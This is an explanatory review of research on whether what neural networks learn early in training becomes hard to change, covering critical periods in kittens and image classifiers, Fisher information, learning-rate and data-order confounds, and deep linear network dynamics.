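# Whether What Neural Networks Learn First Becomes Hard to Change

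## How early learning can constrain later learning

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights one batch of examples at a time, so whatever the network learns first is already in place when later examples arrive. Entrenchment occurs when something learned early limits later learning or survives training meant to change it. Researchers have reported it in image classifiers, in agents that learn by trial and error, and in language models, but they disagree about what causes it and whether it lasts. This matters for language models because developers do most of the training in one long early stage, then rely on much shorter late stages to correct the result.

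### Gradient descent and the learning rate

Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function measures how wrong its outputs are. Calculus then supplies the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \, \nabla L_t(w_t)$$

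Here $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $L_t$ for the loss on that step's batch, and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which scales the size of the update. Training repeats this update on new batches thousands or millions of times. Earlier examples affect an update only through the current weights and, in most practical versions, through running averages of recent gradients kept by the optimiser (the algorithm that applies the updates). So if early learning constrains later learning, it mostly does so by leaving the weights at values from which new data moves them slowly or toward different final values.

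The learning rate typically rises from zero during a short warmup and then decays for much of the run. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Straight to Zero* that this helps because early training has to move away from the random starting point, while late training has to average out the noise from estimating the gradient on small batches. A popular variant, described in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), holds the rate at its peak for a long stretch and lowers it only near the end.

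In the image-classification experiments in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025), the learning rate starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 3% with each epoch, or pass through the data. After 40 epochs it has fallen to about 30% of its initial value, and after 100 to under 5%. At that point, the same gradient moves the weights about a twentieth as far as it would have at the start, so a network can seem hard to change simply because its learning rate has been lowered.

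Decay may also make a network adapt less well to later training. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, some with decay and some without. The models with decay had lower loss at the end of this first stage, but after further training on a narrower dataset, the models without decay scored higher than the best decayed ones, by 0.3 and 1.1 points on average. The researchers searched for a good later learning rate for each model separately, so small steps in the later stage cannot explain the gap. The differences are modest, but they suggest that a learning-rate schedule can affect how well a network adapts even after the schedule has ended.

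### The stages of building a language model

Developers build a language model in stages, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge and varied body of text. Midtraining continues this training on a smaller selection of text, often richer in mathematics and code. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

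Pretraining uses far more data than the stages that follow it. In the fully documented model family that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*, pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining used 100 billion, less than 2% as many. A further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens taught the models to handle long documents. The boundaries between stages are partly conventional. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses the term for any intermediate phase, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than the fine-tuning that follows.

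### Critical periods in kittens

The best-known evidence that a bad start can do lasting harm comes from animals. In the early 1960s, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began sewing one eye shut in newborn kittens. *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, Wiesel's Nobel lecture (1981), reports that kittens kept this way for their first three months were blind in the covered eye. The defect was in the visual cortex, where most cells responded only to the other eye.

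The effect of closing one eye depended strongly on the cat's age. In *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure*, Hubel and Wiesel (1970) closed one eye at different ages and for different lengths of time. Susceptibility began near the start of the fourth week, stayed high for several weeks and disappeared around the end of the third month. Closure for the first three months of life cut the share of cortical cells that the eye could influence from 85% to about 7%, and six days of closure at the sensitive age had a similar effect. More than a year of closure in an adult cat had no detectable effect. After a deprived kitten's eye was reopened, the cortex recovered very little, even over as long as five years, although some vision returned.

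Wiesel and Hubel called this window the critical period. Wiesel saw the same pattern in people. Children born with cataracts often still see poorly after the cataracts are removed, while adults who have had cataracts for years see normally after the same surgery.

In a further experiment, on monkeys, Wiesel's group reopened the covered eye and closed the good one. When they did this at three or six weeks of age, nearly all the recorded cells switched to the eye that had been closed first. When they did it at one year, nothing changed. Early deprivation therefore did its damage quickly, but the damage became irreversible only later. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, go further and argue that closure, and the permanence it brings, is the only defining feature of a critical period. They doubt that a critical period begins suddenly.

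In neural networks, a critical period is a stretch of early training in which a temporary fault in the data, called a deficit, lowers final performance, though the same fault does little harm later. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) extended the term to artificial networks in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, after finding that temporarily blurring the images at the start of training lowered final accuracy.

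The analogy with critical periods in animals needs some care, because an artificial network has no biochemistry to end such a period. *A Minimal and Flexible Model for Investigating Critical Learning Periods* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2024) distinguishes two mechanisms that could produce similar behaviour. A genetic switch might change the rules of learning at a certain age, or the rules might stay the same while a disruption pushes the system towards a different solution, from which it does not return. The closest equivalent to a switch in an artificial network is the learning-rate schedule, which an experimenter can turn off.

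### Three claims under one name

People who say a network has become hard to change may mean any of three things. Suppose a shop trains a chatbot on old customer-service transcripts in which staff open every reply with an apology. It then retrains the chatbot on transcripts that cover new products and contain no apologies.

One possible complaint is that the chatbot no longer learns well. It picks up the new product range more poorly than a network with random weights would after the same training. This is plasticity loss, a decline in the ability to learn from new data within a fixed training budget. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition that amounts to a subtraction:

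$$\text{plasticity loss} = L_{\text{new}}(\text{old network, retrained}) - L_{\text{new}}(\text{fresh network, trained})$$

Both terms measure the loss on the new task after the same optimiser has run with the same budget. A positive result means that the network's earlier training has hindered its learning of the new task.

Forgetting is a different failure, in which the chatbot learns the new products but loses the old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) stress that forgetting concerns performance on old examples, while plasticity loss concerns the ability to learn new ones. A network that forgets easily may still be very plastic.

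The shop might instead complain that the chatbot won't stop apologising. The chatbot learns the new products well, so its plasticity is fine, but it still apologises after enough retraining to have removed a habit it picked up last week. The right comparison here is between the same habit learned early and learned late.

Finally, the chatbot might stop apologizing without fully losing the habit. If the shop later added a few apologetic transcripts, the habit would then return far faster than a chatbot without that past would acquire it. Such fast relearning is a standard sign that earlier learning was not fully erased. Psychologists have long known of similar effects in animals. *The computational nature of memory modification* recounts that an animal that stops responding to a signal may start again after a delay, after a reminder or on return to the place where it first learned the response.

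An experiment on speech recognition shows that early learning can leave a lasting trace while having little effect on how well a network learns something new. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) modelled children adopted abroad, who lose their birth language but later relearn its sounds unusually fast. They trained models on one language for 8,400 updates and then switched abruptly to another. In a German-to-French model, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, barely above the 25.4% that the model's decoder reached on scrambled input. French accuracy ended at 93.6%, against 93.7% for a model that had heard only French. Although German seemed to be lost, models with early exposure to a language relearned it 14% faster than models without that exposure learned it.

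An apparent loss of early learning can also be misleading. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on invented biographies, then only on new ones. Recall of some old facts collapsed, then partly recovered as training on the new facts continued. The model must have retained the old facts, since the later data could not have taught them again. Accuracy measured at a single point in training therefore cannot show whether a model has lost a fact or still stores it but fails to recall it.

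### What "early" gets confused with

Suppose a shop's chatbot was trained on ten years of apologetic transcripts and then one month of new ones. If it keeps apologizing, the reason could be that the old transcripts came first. But there were also more of them, they were a different kind of example, and the chatbot was trained on them for longer and probably while the learning rate was high. Pretraining differs from post-training in all the same ways, so a language model's retention of something from pretraining is very little evidence that order matters.

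Duration is the easiest of these to rule out in animals. Hubel and Wiesel's adult cats had an eye closed for far longer than it took to harm the kittens, so length of deprivation cannot account for the difference. Duration is harder to rule out in networks. Achille and colleagues gave every network 160 epochs of clean images after the blur ended, however long the blur had lasted. All the networks therefore got the same amount of clean data, but the impaired ones trained for longer in total, which might itself have caused the impairment. Plantinga and colleagues instead fixed the total number of updates, so their switched models got less French. When a bad phase comes first, a single comparison cannot equalise both the amount of good data and the total training. Researchers can address this by adding a second control that trains on clean data for the combined length, as Pawlak does.

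In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained two copies of one partly pretrained language model on the same two bodies of text, general web pages and material about safety, in opposite orders. Both copies saw the same content for the same number of tokens, so differences between them had to come from the order of the texts. The safety text helped the model keep refusing harmful requests through later training, but only when it came last.

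Even when an experiment changes only the order of the training data, the learning rate can affect which order works better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs that test this, most of them with mathematical text as the specialised data. With the compute and the amount of mathematics fixed, a decaying learning rate favoured introducing the mathematics earlier, mixed with web text, while a constant rate favoured saving it all for the end. An experimenter who tried only one schedule would have attributed to data order alone a result that depended partly on the learning rate.

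The optimiser's running averages add a smaller complication, because they carry traces of old data over when the training data changes. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that studies of data order seldom separate this effect from the effect of earlier training on the weights. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) separates them by restarting the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule at every change of task, and finds only limited plasticity loss when a small language model is trained on three tasks in a row.

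A fair test of the effect of training order uses the same examples the same number of times, with the same total number of updates, the same learning rate when each body of data arrives, and a matched optimiser state. Even then, early data always has more training after it than late data does, so it has more opportunity to be overwritten. The survival of an early tendency is therefore more informative than the dominance of a late one.

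### Three views

Achille and colleagues argued that early training determines what a network can become. In their view, the network forms strong connections suited to its data in the first few epochs, and those connections barely change afterwards, so training on flawed data for too long at the start does permanent damage, however much good data follows.

On another view, long training makes networks rigid, but this can be repaired, and what they learn first matters much less. Dohare and colleagues keep networks plastic by continually resetting a tiny fraction of little-used units, and Pawlak undoes most of the harm of a bad start by raising the learning rate again.

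The remaining view is that the most recent training matters most, because it sets the state from which the next stage begins. For example, Lu and colleagues found that 500 million tokens at the end of pretraining changed how models responded to identical later training.

These views make different predictions. If early experience fixes the network, a fault at the start of training should do more harm than an equally long fault later, and simple repairs should fail. If long training is the cause, training on enough clean data should make the network just as hard to change, and repairs should work without erasing what it has learned. If the most recent data has the most influence, swapping the order of two datasets should favor whichever now comes last, even at a constant learning rate. None of the three views settles whether an early tendency that has stopped showing is gone or still inside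 the network, which needs separate tests.

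## The case that a bad start does lasting damage

Most of the evidence that early training determines what a network can become comes from image classifiers, and much of it goes back to experiments that Achille and colleagues released in 2017 and presented at a conference in 2019. They wanted to know whether an artificial network would respond to a temporary sensory fault as Hubel and Wiesel's kittens did. Their networks are tiny by today's standards, but later researchers have borrowed heavily from the design of the experiments.

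### Blurred images in early training

Achille and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which passes small filters over an image layer by layer, to sort the photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. For the first $t_0$ epochs, they shrank each photograph from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail much as a cataract would. They then trained the network on the original photographs for another 160 epochs. For comparison, they trained a control network on only the originals for 160 epochs.

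If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and its final error was up to three times the control's. The damage grew smoothly with the length of the blur.

To separate the effect of a bad start from that of a long training run, the researchers ran a second experiment in which the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different points. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still climbing fast, and little or none when it began after accuracy had levelled off. As the first view predicts, a fault of the same length did more damage early than late.

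The peak came after the very beginning of training, though. A network that trained on sharp images for 30 epochs before the blur began was still damaged. Networks seem to be vulnerable throughout the phase of rapid learning, so "what the network learns first" is a slightly misleading description of what matters. The kittens were similar, since they became susceptible only around the fourth week.

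Pawlak repeated the first experiment in 2025 with a widely used network called ResNet-18. Accuracy was about one percentage point lower than in the original work, but it showed the same drop after a long period of training on blurred images.

### Why blur does more harm than noise

Some early faults do no lasting harm. For the first part of training, Achille and colleagues turned the photographs upside down in some runs and shuffled the labels in others, so that every cat might be labeled a truck. In both cases the network quickly returned to its normal accuracy once the fault ended.

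Upside-down images and shuffled labels affect less of the network than blur does. An upside-down photograph still has fine edges and textures, so filters that detect them remain useful when the picture is turned the right way up. Correcting for shuffled labels mainly requires a change in the last layer. Blur removes fine detail, so the network never develops filters for it. Achille and colleagues examined the first-layer filters and found that the control network had many that responded to fine detail, while a network trained on blurred images had only smooth ones. When the blur ended after the critical period, the network failed to learn the missing filters from the sharp images.

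Achille and colleagues also tried a much harsher fault, replacing every photograph with random noise. (They avoided blank images because a network that sees only blanks soon settles on a trivial answer and then cannot train on anything else.) Noise did lasting harm, but less than blur. They argue that noise contains no information about photographs, so the network learns nothing false about them, while blurred photographs contain enough to teach it that images have no fine structure. They point to a parallel in animals, where rearing in darkness can lengthen the critical period and do milder damage than other kinds of deprivation.

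Pawlak's comparison of standard image corruptions broadly fits this account. At moderate severity, changes to brightness or colour saturation did no measurable lasting harm. Fog and several kinds of blur lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, while pixelation, heavy JPEG compression and frosted-glass distortion lowered it more. Random noise was among the most harmful corruptions. But when Pawlak compared much stronger versions of noise, pixelation and blur, noise did the least harm.

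Such damage may not show up in a network's overall accuracy. Pawlak also corrupted the images of only some categories during early training. Afterwards, the network often misclassified images from the unaffected categories as belonging to the affected ones, even when overall accuracy remained high.

Plantinga and colleagues suggest that low-level features might resist change because everything in the later layers is computed from them. Revising a low-level feature disturbs whatever depends on it, whereas few computations depend on a category near the output. In their speech models, the traces of the lost language lay mainly in the lowest four of twelve layers. But those traces did not hinder the second language, so an early feature can persist without doing harm. Blur may be worse because it leaves the network without features it later needs.

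### Ruling out simpler explanations

The most obvious alternative explanation is the falling learning rate, which could make a late blur look harmless. Achille and colleagues tested this by repeating the blur experiment at a constant rate of 0.001. A critical period still appeared, although it lasted for more epochs, so the damage does not require a falling learning rate. The experiment does not settle whether a higher rate would limit the damage, because 0.001 is only a fiftieth of the usual starting rate, and Pawlak greatly reduced the damage by raising the rate again after the blur.

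The choice of optimiser does not seem to matter much either. The researchers found a similar critical period with Adam, a popular optimiser that uses running averages of recent gradients to rescale each weight's updates. The effect also does not depend on photographs or convolution, since it appeared in a plain network trained on handwritten digits at a constant learning rate.

The damage does not seem to come from gradients shrinking towards zero as they pass back through many layers, which would leave the lower layers without a useful training signal. ResNet-18 has shortcut connections that make this less likely, yet its critical period was sharper than that of the ordinary convolutional network. The gradients reaching the first layers of a network trained on blurred images were also no smaller than usual, and if anything larger.

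The same blur reduced accuracy more when Achille and colleagues made the network deeper by adding convolutional layers, while keeping the learning rate constant. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that depth has the same effect in much simpler networks.

Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, also affected the critical period. Networks trained without it had shorter, sharper critical periods, and increasing it made them longer. The researchers suggest that weight decay slows training and limits how far the upper layers can compensate for the blur, which makes the lower layers more likely to learn new features.

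### Fisher information and the early peak

An animal's brain grows and loses connections as it develops, while an artificial network keeps the same connections throughout training. Achille and colleagues argue that the connections can still change in effective strength. To measure this, they asked how much the network's output would change if someone nudged its weights slightly. Write $p_w(y|x)$ for the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to label $y$ for image $x$. For a small nudge $\delta w$, the average change in these probabilities is, up to a constant factor,

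$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{w+\delta w}(y|x)\,\|\,p_w(y|x)\big)\;\propto\;\delta w^\top F\,\delta w$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information:

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y|x)}\big[\nabla_w\log p_w(y|x)\,\nabla_w\log p_w(y|x)^\top\big]$$

If a weight has low Fisher information, changing or deleting it makes little difference to the output. The full matrix has a row and a column for every weight, which is far too many to compute, so the researchers used its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries:

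$$\mathrm{tr}(F)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y|x)}\big[\|\nabla_w\log p_w(y|x)\|^2\big]$$

To estimate the trace, one shows the network an image, draws a label at random from the network's predicted probabilities, ignoring the correct label, and computes the gradient of the drawn label's log-probability. The trace is the average squared length of this gradient over many images.

In normal training, Achille and colleagues found that the trace rose steeply at first, then fell once accuracy began to level off, even though accuracy was still improving slightly. One might have expected the trace to keep rising as the network took in more information about its training data. They interpret the rise as memorisation and the fall as a kind of pruning, in which the network sheds redundant connections. They compare this pattern to the development of the visual cortex in macaques, which gains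 synapses rapidly and then loses many of them.

The trace could also have fallen because the network's predictions became more certain, without any connections being pruned. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and puts an input $x$ in one of two classes with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-wx})$. Its Fisher information is $x^2p(1-p)$. With $x=1$, this falls from 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 to about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99.

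The researchers then looked at each layer separately. In a network trained on sharp images, the middle layers had the most Fisher information. After 100 epochs of blurred images, the upper layers had the most, and this barely changed when the sharp images returned. When the blur ended earlier, the information moved back towards the middle layers and the lasting damage was smaller. Turning the images upside down did not affect the distribution. Achille and colleagues call the network's ability to redistribute information between layers "Information Plasticity" and argue that the critical period ends when the network loses it. The term is narrower than plasticity in the usual sense, because it describes where in the network the important weights lie and does not directly measure how well the network learns new data.

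They also interpret the result geometrically. The loss can be pictured as a landscape with a height for every setting of the weights, and Fisher information approximates its curvature. On this interpretation, a network early in training moves through narrow, steep passes and then settles in a broad valley. If the data changes after that, the network is trapped in a valley that suits the old data.

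### What the correlation shows

The main evidence linking Fisher information to critical periods is a correlation. When Achille and colleagues plotted the harm done by a blur against the epoch at which it began, the curve closely followed the rise and fall of the trace. The two measurements are separate, since the trace comes from a single network trained without blurred images and the harm comes from the final test errors of many networks trained with them. So an ordinary training run may be enough to tell when a network is vulnerable.

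The correlation does not show that the rise in Fisher information makes a network vulnerable. In the same early epochs, accuracy improves fastest and, under the usual schedule, the updates are largest. Any of these could cause the vulnerability, or they could all result from something else. The match is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers fitted one curve to the other using an exponential function with three adjustable constants. Two smooth curves that each rise and fall once will often agree fairly well after such a fit.

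Later work has made the relationship between trace and accuracy harder to interpret. In Achille and colleagues' experiments, blurred networks had a higher trace and lower accuracy. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, found the opposite when they varied the timing of weight decay. Networks whose trace reached a higher peak ended up more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92, while the trace at the end of training had no significant correlation with accuracy. They suggest that too much and too little curvature may both be harmful. If so, a high trace is not in itself a sign of damage.

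Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, note that several earlier groups, including Achille's, had suggested that early curvature affects final performance but had not tested this directly. They tested it by adding a penalty on the trace to the loss. Without the penalty, a learning rate 10 to 30 times too small gave a high early trace and lowered test accuracy by up to nine percentage points. The penalty restored the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories, it raised one network's accuracy from 36.9% to 49.9%, compared with 45.9% at a well-chosen learning rate. Starting the penalty at a later epoch did not close the gap.

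In another experiment, they trained two networks for 20 epochs, one with strong regularisation and one with weak. Regularisation is any measure that discourages a network from fitting chance details of its training examples. They then continued training eight copies of each network under the same weak regularisation. The copies that began with a high trace always ended in more sharply curved regions of the loss, which suggests that the early state had a lasting influence. These experiments test cause and effect better than a correlation does, but they concern learning rates and regularisation, so they do not show that lowering the trace would protect a network from blur.

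### Regularisation that matters only early

Golatkar and colleagues treated the absence of regularisation as a deficit. They studied weight decay and data augmentation, which they did by randomly cropping and mirroring the training images. They trained most of their networks for 200 epochs.

Turning weight decay off after about 100 epochs did not harm final accuracy. Turning it on 50 epochs late raised the test error from 5% to 7%, even though those networks then trained with the same penalty for the remaining 150 epochs. Applying weight decay for only 50 epochs improved accuracy by 1.92 percentage points if it began at the start of training and by 0.24 points if it began at epoch 50. The timing of data augmentation mattered much less.

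The networks' weights kept changing noticeably after the researchers switched weight decay on or off, but accuracy stayed about the same. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that early training leads a network into a region with many solutions of similar quality, and that later training only moves it around within that region. This claim is weaker than saying that early connections become fixed, and it fits the evidence better.

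A NeurIPS reviewer of *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019) raised a serious objection. Networks that began weight decay late had already grown large weights, which still seemed to be shrinking when training ended, so the networks might have caught up with more time. The reviewer also objected that the two datasets were very similar. The published abstract by Golatkar and colleagues addresses this second point by listing two more datasets, including the much larger ImageNet, and another augmentation method.

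The learning rate is also a problem here. The results held when the rate fell in steps instead of smoothly, but a test with a constant rate was inconclusive because the networks ended with almost twice the usual test error. This part of the case therefore lacks the control that Achille and colleagues provided for blur.

### Learning to combine two inputs

Hubel and Wiesel covered only one eye, so the deprived eye had to compete with a healthy one. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, built a network with a similar arrangement. One pathway received the left half of each CIFAR-10 image, the other received the right half, and the network added the two signals at a later stage. They blurred the right half for a number of epochs and then trained for 180 more on sharp images.

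To see which input each unit depended on, they calculated how much its output varied when one input changed and the other stayed the same. If $V_i^A$ is the variance of unit $i$ due to input $A$, and $V_i^B$ the variance due to input $B$, then its relative source variance is

$$\mathrm{RSV}_i=\frac{V_i^A-V_i^B}{V_i^A+V_i^B}$$

A unit scores 1 if it responds only to $A$, −1 if it responds only to $B$, and 0 if it responds equally to both. After normal training, most units scored near 0. After a long enough blur, most responded only to the half that had always been sharp, even though both halves were now equally informative. Wiesel had found much the same in the visual cortex of monkeys. Accuracy also fell, but much less, because the network could still classify many images from the always-sharp half alone. Accuracy can therefore understate how much a bad start has changed a network internally.

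Mismatched inputs can also do damage, even when both are sharp. In another experiment, the two halves came from different photographs, and the network had to name one of them, chosen at random. When matching halves returned, the units remained specialised in one side or the other. The researchers compare this to strabismus, in which misaligned eyes send the brain mismatched images.

The damage was greater when the task required combining the inputs. Kleinman and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to recognise human actions from two frames of a video. For a short period, they took the two frames from different videos. When this period came early in training, it lowered final accuracy by up to 20%. They suggest that the common practice of training separate networks on text and images before joining them may do similar damage, although they did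 not test such systems.

A different training objective largely prevented the damage. The researchers hid parts of both frames and trained the network to fill them in, so that information from one frame could help to reconstruct the other. They then trained it on the actions for 20 epochs. These networks were far less sensitive to early mismatched frames. The final 20 epochs probably do not explain the improvement, because the balance of the units between the two frames hardly changed during them. The harm from an early fault therefore also depends on whether the training objective lets one input crowd out the other. Kleinman and colleagues found that a similar competition in linear networks eventually corrects itself.

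### When the critical period ends

If critical periods were a basic stage in a network's development, one might expect them to end at a predictable time. Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, tried to detect the end while training was still under way. They compared the network's current weights $\theta^i$ with its random starting weights $\theta^0$ using the cosine distance, which measures the angle between them:

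$$d_i = 1-\frac{\theta^0\cdot\theta^i}{\|\theta^0\|\,\|\theta^i\|}$$

This distance grows quickly at first and then more slowly. The researchers rescaled the graph of distance against epochs, fitted a straight line to each five-epoch stretch, and declared the critical period over when the line's angle dropped below 45 degrees.

For one network on CIFAR-10, that happened at epoch 24. To check this, they ran 200 full training runs, each cutting the augmented data from three copies of every image to one at a different epoch. Cutting it at epoch 24 gave nearly the same accuracy as never cutting it, although cutting it at about epoch 60 or later gave slightly better results. In other tests, the method reduced training time by up to 60%, usually with little loss of accuracy.

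The method can save computation, but it is less informative about critical periods in the original sense. It finds the point after which extra augmentation no longer helps enough to justify the computation, and Fukase and colleagues did not test it on blur or any other fault. They chose the 45-degree threshold because it worked in their early experiments, and the angle depends on how one scales the graph. One of their results also shows that late training can matter a great deal. When they trained some networks on 1% of the data at a time after the critical period, bringing back the full augmented data for only the last epoch raised accuracy by up to 11 percentage points on CIFAR-100.

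The timing also varies with ordinary training settings. A forum post, *epoch wise critical periods and singular learning theory*, describes a replication of the blur experiment in which the damage stopped growing once the blur had lasted 80 to 100 epochs. With half as many images in each batch, this took 120 to 160 epochs. Halving the batch size also doubles the number of updates per epoch, so the period lasted for about three times as many updates. This is a single informal experiment, but together with the effects of weight decay and learning rate, it suggests that the timing depends on how the network is trained.

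### Larger networks may suffer less

The most recent evidence that a bad start does lasting damage applies mainly to narrow networks, which have few units in each layer. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained small image classifiers first on pictures with random labels, then on the real task until performance stopped improving. Narrow networks ended up clearly worse than networks of the same size that had started with the real task. The gap shrank sharply as the networks became wider and almost disappeared in the widest ones.

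The narrow networks were large enough to learn the real task, because they learned it when it came first. Harwani and Zheng found that the narrow networks tended to reuse the units that had been most active on the early data, while wider networks relied more on other units. Networks of every size had mostly lost the early behaviour, so the damage outlasted the behaviour that caused it. However, a quarter of the later updates still used randomly labelled images, so the experiment does not show the effect of a purely temporary fault.

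The researchers also trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. Some spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and others spent it on English. All of them then trained mostly on English. At every size, the models that started with something else ended up worse at predicting English text, but the models that started with English had seen about twice as much of it. Harwani and Zheng say that each half was long enough for training to largely converge, which makes the extra English less important but doesn't rule it out as a cause. They also ran one learning-rate schedule across both halves instead of restarting it for the second.

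## Why depth preserves what is learned first

It is hard to tell why a bad start damages an image classifier, because its accuracy, features and curvature all change at once. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto therefore looked for critical periods in a much simpler system, a network in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Stacking such layers does not expand what the network can compute, since a product of matrices is another matrix, but it does change how the network learns. In simple cases, researchers can work out the whole course of learning on paper.

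Their main model has two pathways, A and B, each with $D$ layers. Both receive the same input $x$, and the network adds their outputs:

$$y = \left(W_A^D \cdots W_A^1 + W_B^D \cdots W_B^1\right)x$$

Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice introduced the model in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (2022) to study whether parallel pathways in a brain would share features or divide them up. Kleinman and his co-authors extended it by temporarily blocking one pathway, much as Hubel and Wiesel had covered one eye.

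### Modes

If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, everything the network can learn from its data is contained in one matrix, the correlation between inputs and desired outputs. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into separate pieces:

$$\Sigma = \sum_\alpha S_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top$$

Each piece, called a mode, pairs an input pattern $v_\alpha$ with an output pattern $u_\alpha$, and its singular value $S_\alpha$ measures how strongly the two are related.

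Shi and colleagues used a dataset of eight items and fifteen properties, arranged like a family tree. All eight items share one property, each half of the tree (animals and plants, say) shares another, each pair shares another, and every item has one of its own. The strongest mode, with a singular value of about 3.9, captures what the eight items have in common. The next, at 2.6, separates animals from plants. Two modes at 1.7 separate the pairs within each half, and four at 1 separate the members of each pair. Modes that capture widely shared structure are therefore stronger than those that capture fine distinctions.

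### How fast each pathway learns

Take a single mode of strength $S$. Suppose that each layer of pathway A multiplies this mode by the same number $w_A$, and each layer of B by the same number $w_B$. Weights like these are called balanced. They stay balanced during training, and small random weights come close to being balanced. The contribution of A to the mode is then $K_A = w_A^D$, that of B is $K_B = w_B^D$, and the loss is

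$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S - K_A - K_B\right)^2$$

Gradient descent with very small steps changes each layer of A at the rate

$$\frac{dw_A}{dt} = w_A^{D-1}\left(S - K_A - K_B\right)$$

The factor $w_A^{D-1}$ appears because a change in one layer affects the output only after passing through the other $D-1$ layers. If those layers are weak, the change barely matters, and the gradient is small. Since $K_A = w_A^D$, the chain rule gives $dK_A/dt = D\,w_A^{D-1}\,dw_A/dt$. Substituting the line above, and writing $w_A$ in terms of $K_A$, gives

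$$\frac{dK_A}{dt} = D\,K_A^{\,2-2/D}\left(S - K_A - K_B\right)$$

The equation for B is the same with $K_B$ in front. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived the one-pathway version of this equation in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

The last factor, the remaining error, is the same for both pathways, but $K^{2-2/D}$ depends on each pathway's current share, $K$. At depth 1 it equals 1, so a pathway's share has no effect on how fast it learns. At depth 2 it equals $K$, so a pathway with twice the share grows twice as fast. At depth 4 it equals $K^{3/2}$, and as depth increases further, the exponent approaches 2.

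### Why strong modes come first

With one pathway of two layers, a mode that starts at a small value $K_0$ reaches half its full strength after a time

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2S}\ln\frac{S-K_0}{K_0}$$

Starting from 0.01, a mode of strength 1 takes 2.3 units of time to become half learned, and a mode of strength 10 takes 0.35. By then, the weaker mode has grown only to 0.02. Each mode stays near zero for a while, rises steeply and then levels off. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a nonlinear network with tanh hidden units, though they warn that the match probably depends on the task.

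At depth 1, strong and weak modes all reach half their final strength at the same time. So depth creates both the order of learning and the advantage for whichever pathway is ahead. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) extends the idea to linear networks in which gates switch pathways on and off for different inputs. It reports that pathways reused across more of the task learn faster in these networks, which biases them towards shared representations.

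A mode stops growing in both pathways when its remaining error reaches zero, even if B has hardly begun to learn it. The equation then doesn't move the pathways towards equal shares, because any two shares that add up to $S$ fit the data perfectly.

### A worked example

Suppose that $S$ is 10 and both pathways start at 0.01. A brief block stops B from learning while A grows to 0.5. The block then ends, and both pathways learn freely. Dividing one growth equation by the other removes the shared error:

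$$\frac{dK_A}{dK_B} = \left(\frac{K_A}{K_B}\right)^{2-2/D}$$

Integrating this gives a quantity that stays constant for the rest of training. Because the final shares add up to 10, this constant determines each pathway's final share.

| Depth | What stays constant | Final share of A | Final share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $K_A - K_B = 0.49$ | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | $K_A / K_B = 50$ | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | $1/\sqrt{K_B} - 1/\sqrt{K_A} = 8.59$ | 9.99 | 0.013 |

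When the block ends, A and B grow at the same speed at depth 1. At depth 2, A grows 50 times as fast as B, and at depth 4 about 350 times as fast. By the time A has removed the error at depth 4, B has grown only from 0.01 to 0.013. Depth preserves the early advantage because it makes a weak pathway grow slowly, so A removes the shared error before B can catch up.

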